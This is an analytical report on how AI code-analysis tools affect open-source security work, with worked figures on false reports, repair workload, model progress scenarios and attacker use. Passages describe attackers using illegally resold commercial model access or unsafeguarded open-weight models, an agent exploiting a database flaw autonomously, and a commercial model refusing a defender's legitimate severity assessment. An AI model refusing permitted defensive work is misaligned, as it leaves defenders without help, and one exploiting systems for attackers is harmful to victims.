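In November 2026, Torvalds wondered whether the kernel's flood of AI-prompted changes had peaked (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). If so, today's tools may have found most of what they can find, or fewer people may be looking. Duplicate reports could help show which, because they should become more common if the same number of people are searching a shrinking supply of bugs, and rarer if people are losing interest.

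### Fixing, releasing and installing

Confirming a report doesn't protect users until they install a fix. SRLabs gives an early example from Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws. The announcement described three in detail, but in late February a reader noticed that the fixes for two of them didn't seem to be in any released version of the software.

A single flaw takes considerable work. Stenberg's list for curl includes checking the claim, judging its importance, writing the fix, finding when the mistake entered the code, and writing a public explanation. Of the 45 claims in the OSS-Scanner email, 41 needed some kind of fix. When Stenberg wrote about them later that month, 11 of the bugs were still open, and nobody had yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs reported with them.

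Even an urgent fix can take weeks. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that curl rated as high severity. curl had published only two others at that level since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, but didn't want to rush and introduce new mistakes. The fix came out on October 14, 29 days after the report.

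Users then have to install it, and the maintainers can't do that for them. A large US power company once asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library on its computers. He couldn't, because an unknown application had installed the copy, and only that application's maker could replace it without risking a crash. Thousands of Windows programs use the library.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman puts the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attacks on exploited flaws start, on average, a week before the flaw becomes public. Faster fixes help only if users install them quickly, and more findings mean more updates to install.

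### Why better reports can mean more work

Better models have already removed much of the burden of false and vague reports. Stenberg wrote in autumn 2026 that slop was practically gone and that reports often included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest things for a reporter to produce. AI reports are still far too long, and AI tools, like human reporters, are still poor at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

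However, a true report takes more work than a false one. Bad reports used to take curl's team a few minutes to dismiss, unless they were well written. Suppose a wrong report takes two hours in total, an ordinary bug six and a vulnerability 20. The first column below has 20 reports in a month, 5% of them vulnerabilities. The second has 40 reports, with roughly the shares that curl saw in 2026:

| | Older models | Better models |
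|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 15 (30 hours) | 17 (34 hours) |
| Ordinary bugs | 4 (24 hours) | 17 (102 hours) |
| Vulnerabilities | 1 (20 hours) | 6 (120 hours) |
| Total work | 74 hours | 256 hours |

The share of time spent on false reports falls from 41% to 13%, but total time more than triples, to 256 hours. Eliminating false reports would save only 34 of those hours, while halving the time spent on each real problem would save 111. For a project in this position, help with repairs is now worth more than further gains in precision.

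### Automatic confirmation and repair

Automatic confirmation is fairly good at establishing whether a problem exists. OSS-Scanner sent curl a test to reproduce each finding, and only 4 of its 45 claims (9%) described no real problem. But 40 of the 45 (89%) were not vulnerabilities by the team's standard. A test can show that an odd combination of settings makes curl misbehave, but not that anyone would use that combination. Stenberg sees many such reports and has begun to reject more of them. The team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because reporters can appeal and another organization would then add them to the public list.

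Automatic repair is harder to assess. OSS-Scanner proposed fixes for many of its findings, but Stenberg gives no success rate. Stenberg says some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Someone has to review every proposed fix, as the backwards finding shows, because accepting the fix for that finding would have made curl less safe.

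Maintainers may soon receive more fixes than bug reports. This recently happened in one part of the Linux kernel with AI-written fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. A correct fix saves a maintainer the work of writing one, but the maintainer still has to check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Tests can do part of this checking. curl runs about 200 automatic checks on each proposed change before anyone spends time on it, which is one reason bad code contributions never troubled the project as much as bad security reports did.

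## What to expect of code analysis tools if gains continue, slow or stay uneven

A team that scans its own code faces the same work as curl's maintainers, and model progress will affect how that work divides between checking false reports and making repairs. The earlier worked example, with 100 flaws in 100,000 pieces of code, gives a rough idea of the split. The first check found 80 of the flaws and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound pieces, and the second check left 72 real reports and 50 false ones. The three cases below change the example's inputs, which are all assumptions chosen for illustration.

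### If models stand still

Suppose no future model is better than today's, and that today's model finds 70 of the 100 flaws in every scan, has an even chance of finding each of another 20, and never finds the last ten. One scan then finds 80 on average, as before. Five scans together find an average of 89.4, but they produce almost five times as many false reports if each scan makes its mistakes at random.

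Now let engineers improve the harness. Assume that it never showed the model five of the ten flaws that no scan found, and that the model recognizes them once it sees them. Assume also that a stricter second check rejects 99% of false reports instead of 95%, and still keeps 90% of the real ones:

| | Flaws found by first check | False reports from first check | Real reports left | False reports left | Final precision |
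|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 80 | 999 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Five scans | 89.4 | 4,896 | 80 | 245 | 25% |
| Five scans, better harness | 94.4 | 4,896 | 85 | 49 | 63% |

The same model's final recall is now 85% instead of 72%. Further scans would add almost nothing, because the model can't recognize the remaining five flaws. The extra scans needn't cost much. Provos, writing for APNIC, put the cost of one investigation of a moderately sized project at $30 to $150, depending on the model.

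*GUITAR-Bench* (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of repeated runs shrinks in a related kind of testing, where agents search an app's screens for planted defects. For a DeepSeek model, a second run added 8.2 percentage points of recall, a third 4.4 and a fourth 2.1, bringing recall to 35.8%. If the gains kept halving, more runs would not raise recall much above 38%.

Changing the harness helped the strongest model much more than two weaker ones. Claude Opus 5.5 found 42% of the defects with a simple harness and 73% with Claude Code, while its precision rose from 11% to 31%. The same change raised one weaker model's recall by four points and lowered the other's by three. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, better prompts mainly helped weaker models, so the benefit seems to depend on what the harness adds.

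A team can also add other models to find flaws that one model misses. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, 24 combinations of model and agent software together found 265 security flaws in two scans each, and the best single combination found 160. The team would then miss only the flaws that every available model misses.

### If gains continue

Suppose instead that better models wrongly flag only 0.1% of sound code and still find 80 of the 100 flaws. The first check then makes 100 false reports instead of 999, and its precision rises from 7% to 44%. The original second check leaves 72 real reports and five false ones, a precision of 94%. Better models would presumably find more flaws too, but finding 95 instead of 80 would raise the first check's precision only to 49%.

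The second check becomes less valuable as the model improves. It used to remove 949 false reports and now removes 95, but it still removes eight real ones. A team that worries most about missed flaws might do better to drop the check and read all 180 reports. Continued gains can therefore make this year's investment in a harness obsolete.

Precision will fall again as the team fixes its code. If 20 flaws remain and the model still finds 80% of them, it reports 16 real flaws and 100 false ones, so the first check's precision is 14%. To return to 44%, the rate of wrongly flagged code would have to fall fivefold again, to 0.02%. Models would have to keep improving for the reports to stay equally useful, and a team that watched only precision could mistake this for a plateau.

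### If gains stay uneven

For the third case, assume that half of the 100 flaws are machine-checkable and half depend on judgment, such as who should have access to a record. After all checks, the tool reports 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The roughly 1,000 false reports are also evenly split. Running the program rejects 95% of those about machine-checkable flaws but, to take the worst case, none of the others:

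| Kind of flaw | Reported | Missed | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | 47.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 66% |
| Judgment-dependent | 20 | 30 | 500 | 4% |
| Total | 67.5 | 32.5 | 525 | 11% |

Overall recall is 67.5%, which is lower than in the original example only because this case assumes that half of the flaws are hard to recognize. More than nine in ten of the missed flaws depend on judgment.

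Further progress on machine-checkable flaws would hardly change overall recall. If an earlier model found 75% of them, the improvement to 95% raised overall recall from 57.5% to 67.5%, but reaching 100% would add only 2.5 points. The tool would seem to have reached a plateau even if its model kept improving quickly at everything a program can check.

Human reviewers are most useful in the parts of the code where the tool misses the most flaws. Suppose a reviewer has time to read half of the code and notices 60% of the flaws in it. If that half contains all the judgment-dependent flaws, the reviewer finds 18 of the 30 that the tool missed. In a randomly chosen half, the reviewer would find about ten missed flaws, counting both kinds.

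The flaws that tools miss do cluster, though not always around what the owners intended. *Recall Without Discrimination* examined 18 flaws missed by MULTIVER, a system that combines the verdicts of several agents. Seven involved functions that seemed to make input safe but failed in unusual cases, six required specialist knowledge of cryptography, and five were spread over several files. A team that knows which kinds of flaws its own tool misses can direct its reviewers to them.

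### From time horizons to error rates

METR's chart can't be used to predict next year's error rates, because a longer time horizon doesn't imply any particular fall in false reports or misses. To wrongly flag 0.1% of sound code instead of 1%, a tool must judge that code correctly 99.9% of the time instead of 99%. METR publishes time horizons only for success rates up to 80%, and the horizons differ greatly between success rates.

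The tasks also differ. METR gives a model something to accomplish, while in the worked example the model should report nothing for 999 out of 1,000 pieces of code. A model could become much better at long tasks without becoming any less likely to report a doubtful flaw.

A tool's error rates also depend on how it turns a model's outputs into reports, and the share of flaws it finds can more than double without any change in the model. MULTIVER found 82% of the flaws but also flagged 85% of the corrected versions. With a different rule for combining its agents' votes, it found about 38% of the flaws and flagged 35% of the corrected versions. Neither rule did much better than chance at separating flawed code from corrected code, since a program that flagged 85% of all code at random would also find about 85% of the flaws. Corrected code is an especially hard test because it differs so little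 from the original, so the false alarm rates would be lower on ordinary code.

To link the trends, researchers would have to run several generations of models in the same harness, on the same code, with the same budget. The code would need known flaws that none of the models had seen in training, and a large amount of sound code. They could then fit a formula such as this one, where h is a model's time horizon:

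error rate = k × h^(−b)

Suppose three successive models wrongly flag 1%, 0.5% and 0.25% of sound code, and each has a horizon four times as long as the last. Then b is 0.5, and cutting the share of sound code wrongly flagged to a tenth requires a horizon 100 times as long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, that would take about two years. If b were 0.1, it would take about ten years.

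The true value for code analysis is unknown. It may differ between misses and false reports, and between kinds of flaws. Measuring it also takes a lot of code, because a tool must check about 3,000 pieces of sound code without a false report before anyone can be 95% confident that its false-report rate is below 0.1%.

### Attackers with the same models

Attackers can use the same models to find flaws that a team has missed or not yet fixed. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre says they are doing so more often. In its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, 2026, three officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

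Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers combine harnesses built for authorized security testing with either cheap models that anyone can download or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The harness quickly tests everything the target exposes to the internet. Some victims had outages, and others lost control of their systems.

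Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

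The evidence of a rise in attacks is recent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on November 3 that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that vendors were uncovering. Part of the later increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI-assisted attacks. But the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker gave only basic instructions and the agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes.

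Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker gets a clear signal when an attack works, which suits automated tools. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a mistaken fix can take down the system it was meant to protect.

Finding memory errors in one's own code is an exception, because a crash gives the defender a clear signal too. For flaws that take judgment to recognize, the attacker's advantage may be larger than it seems. A thief can see that a customer's invoices are worth stealing without knowing who was supposed to have access to them, which a reviewer has to know. Uneven progress could therefore help attackers exploit the flaws that code analysis tools miss.

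Safeguards can also hinder defenders more than attackers. When Provos was using a commercial model to assess how serious a newly found flaw was, the model refused to finish. An attacker using a downloaded model without such safeguards would not have that problem.

Others are more hopeful. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint article with the NCSC, raises the possibility of "game-changing improvements" for defenders, including in making systems harder to attack. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Defenders who own the code can read all of it and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. But that advantage depends on installing the fixes, and Chismon is mainly concerned about the risk of installing them on live systems.

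### Why a plateau would let attackers catch up

Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best commercial ones. The estimates depend on what people measure:

- Raschka compares general capability and finds that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model matched a score that a public commercial model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.
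- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for cybersecurity. That comparison dates from October and doesn't include the model that leads Raschka's list, which came out in November.

Attackers lag by a period of time, so they stay behind only as long as the leading models keep improving. Stewart reports that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity index. The leading commercial models scored 171, up from 165 in April. If commercial models never got past 171, open-weight models could still catch up, which would take about half a year if the lag held.

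Open-weight models might take longer to catch up if the plateau came from the cost of training, since their developers would face that cost too. But better methods have historically halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a billion-dollar training run would cost $125 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

Some attackers don't need to wait, because they can buy resold access to commercial models or put an older model in a better harness. In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own, which matches what it now sees.

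The lag before open-weight models catch up gives defenders a limited time to search for flaws with better models than most attackers have. After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but the agency expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. By then, many more attackers may be able to find flaws that only the best models can find today, even if the best models haven't improved.

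### Decisions that hold in all three cases

Checking findings independently of the model that produced them makes sense however models develop. SRLabs recommends that nobody start work on a finding without a way to reproduce it, a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to a sensitive action. If models stop improving, these checks make repeated scans practical. If gains continue, there are fewer findings to check. If progress is uneven, the checks quickly settle the findings a machine can verify, leaving people more time for the rest.

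Another is to test every new model on the team's own past flaws before switching to it. If the team has kept those flaws private, the model can't have learned about them in training. The test should include the corrected versions of the code, to measure false reports, and should count flaws that a machine can check separately from those that require judgment. The team should run each model several times, since no model that Neef and colleagues tested gave the same results every time.

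Small tests can still be misleading. A model that finds 80% of flaws on average will usually find between 13 and 19 in a sample of 20, so an improvement from 16 to 18 may be luck. Comparing which flaws the old and new models each found is more informative than comparing their totals.

Capacity to fix flaws is also worth paying for in every case. Suppose, as in the earlier example about maintainers, that a false report takes two hours and a real vulnerability 20. The reports left after all checks then create this much work, for a single scan unless the table gives another number:

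| Case | False reports | Hours on false reports | Real flaws | Hours on real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 100 | 72 | 1,440 |
| Models stand still (five scans, better harness) | 49 | 98 | 85 | 1,700 |
| Gains continue | 5 | 10 | 72 | 1,440 |
| Gains stay uneven | 525 | 1,050 | 67.5 | 1,350 |

Across the cases, the hours spent on real flaws differ by only about a quarter, while the hours spent on false reports differ by a factor of about 100. A team can therefore plan its repair work without knowing which case will occur. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organizations to fix systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days. Working that fast also requires good tests and a way to undo a bad update. Johnson notes that US policymakers are looking into outages that seem to come partly from the rush to fix flaws found by AI.

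### Decisions that depend on the forecast

Dropping human review is reasonable only if gains continue, and then only for some of the work. If the tool's final precision is 94%, a team might send reports straight to the engineers who fix the code. If gains stay uneven, the same policy would send those engineers 500 false reports about permissions and similar rules, and nobody would be looking for the 30 flaws the tool missed.

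Security practitioners disagree about how much to rely on AI. SRLabs starts its audits by hand, brings in AI late and for narrow purposes, and has experts review nearly every AI finding. Provos is much more optimistic, favoring frequent, broad AI audits and arguing that proof by execution quickly removes false positives, but Provos still guided the analysis of how serious a flaw was. Officials lean toward caution when AI agents can act on their own. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC called in August for "active human oversight" of such agents. Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

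Signing a long contract for a tool tied to one model is a bet that models will stop improving. If they do, the vendor can keep refining its harness for that model, and a three-year discount may be a good deal. If gains continue and open-weight models stay three to seven months behind the leading models, a free model could match the contract's model within the first year. The decision depends much less on the forecast if the contract lets the team change models, and leave if the tool does worse on flaws in the team's own code.

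The number of people a team needs to sort through reports depends even more on which case comes true. False reports take 10 hours of work per scan if gains continue and 1,050 hours, more than half a year of full-time work, if gains stay uneven. Temporary help is safer than permanent staff until the team's own tests show which case it is in. People who understand the business's rules and can repair code are safer permanent hires, because they can move from sorting reports to fixing flaws if the false reports disappear.
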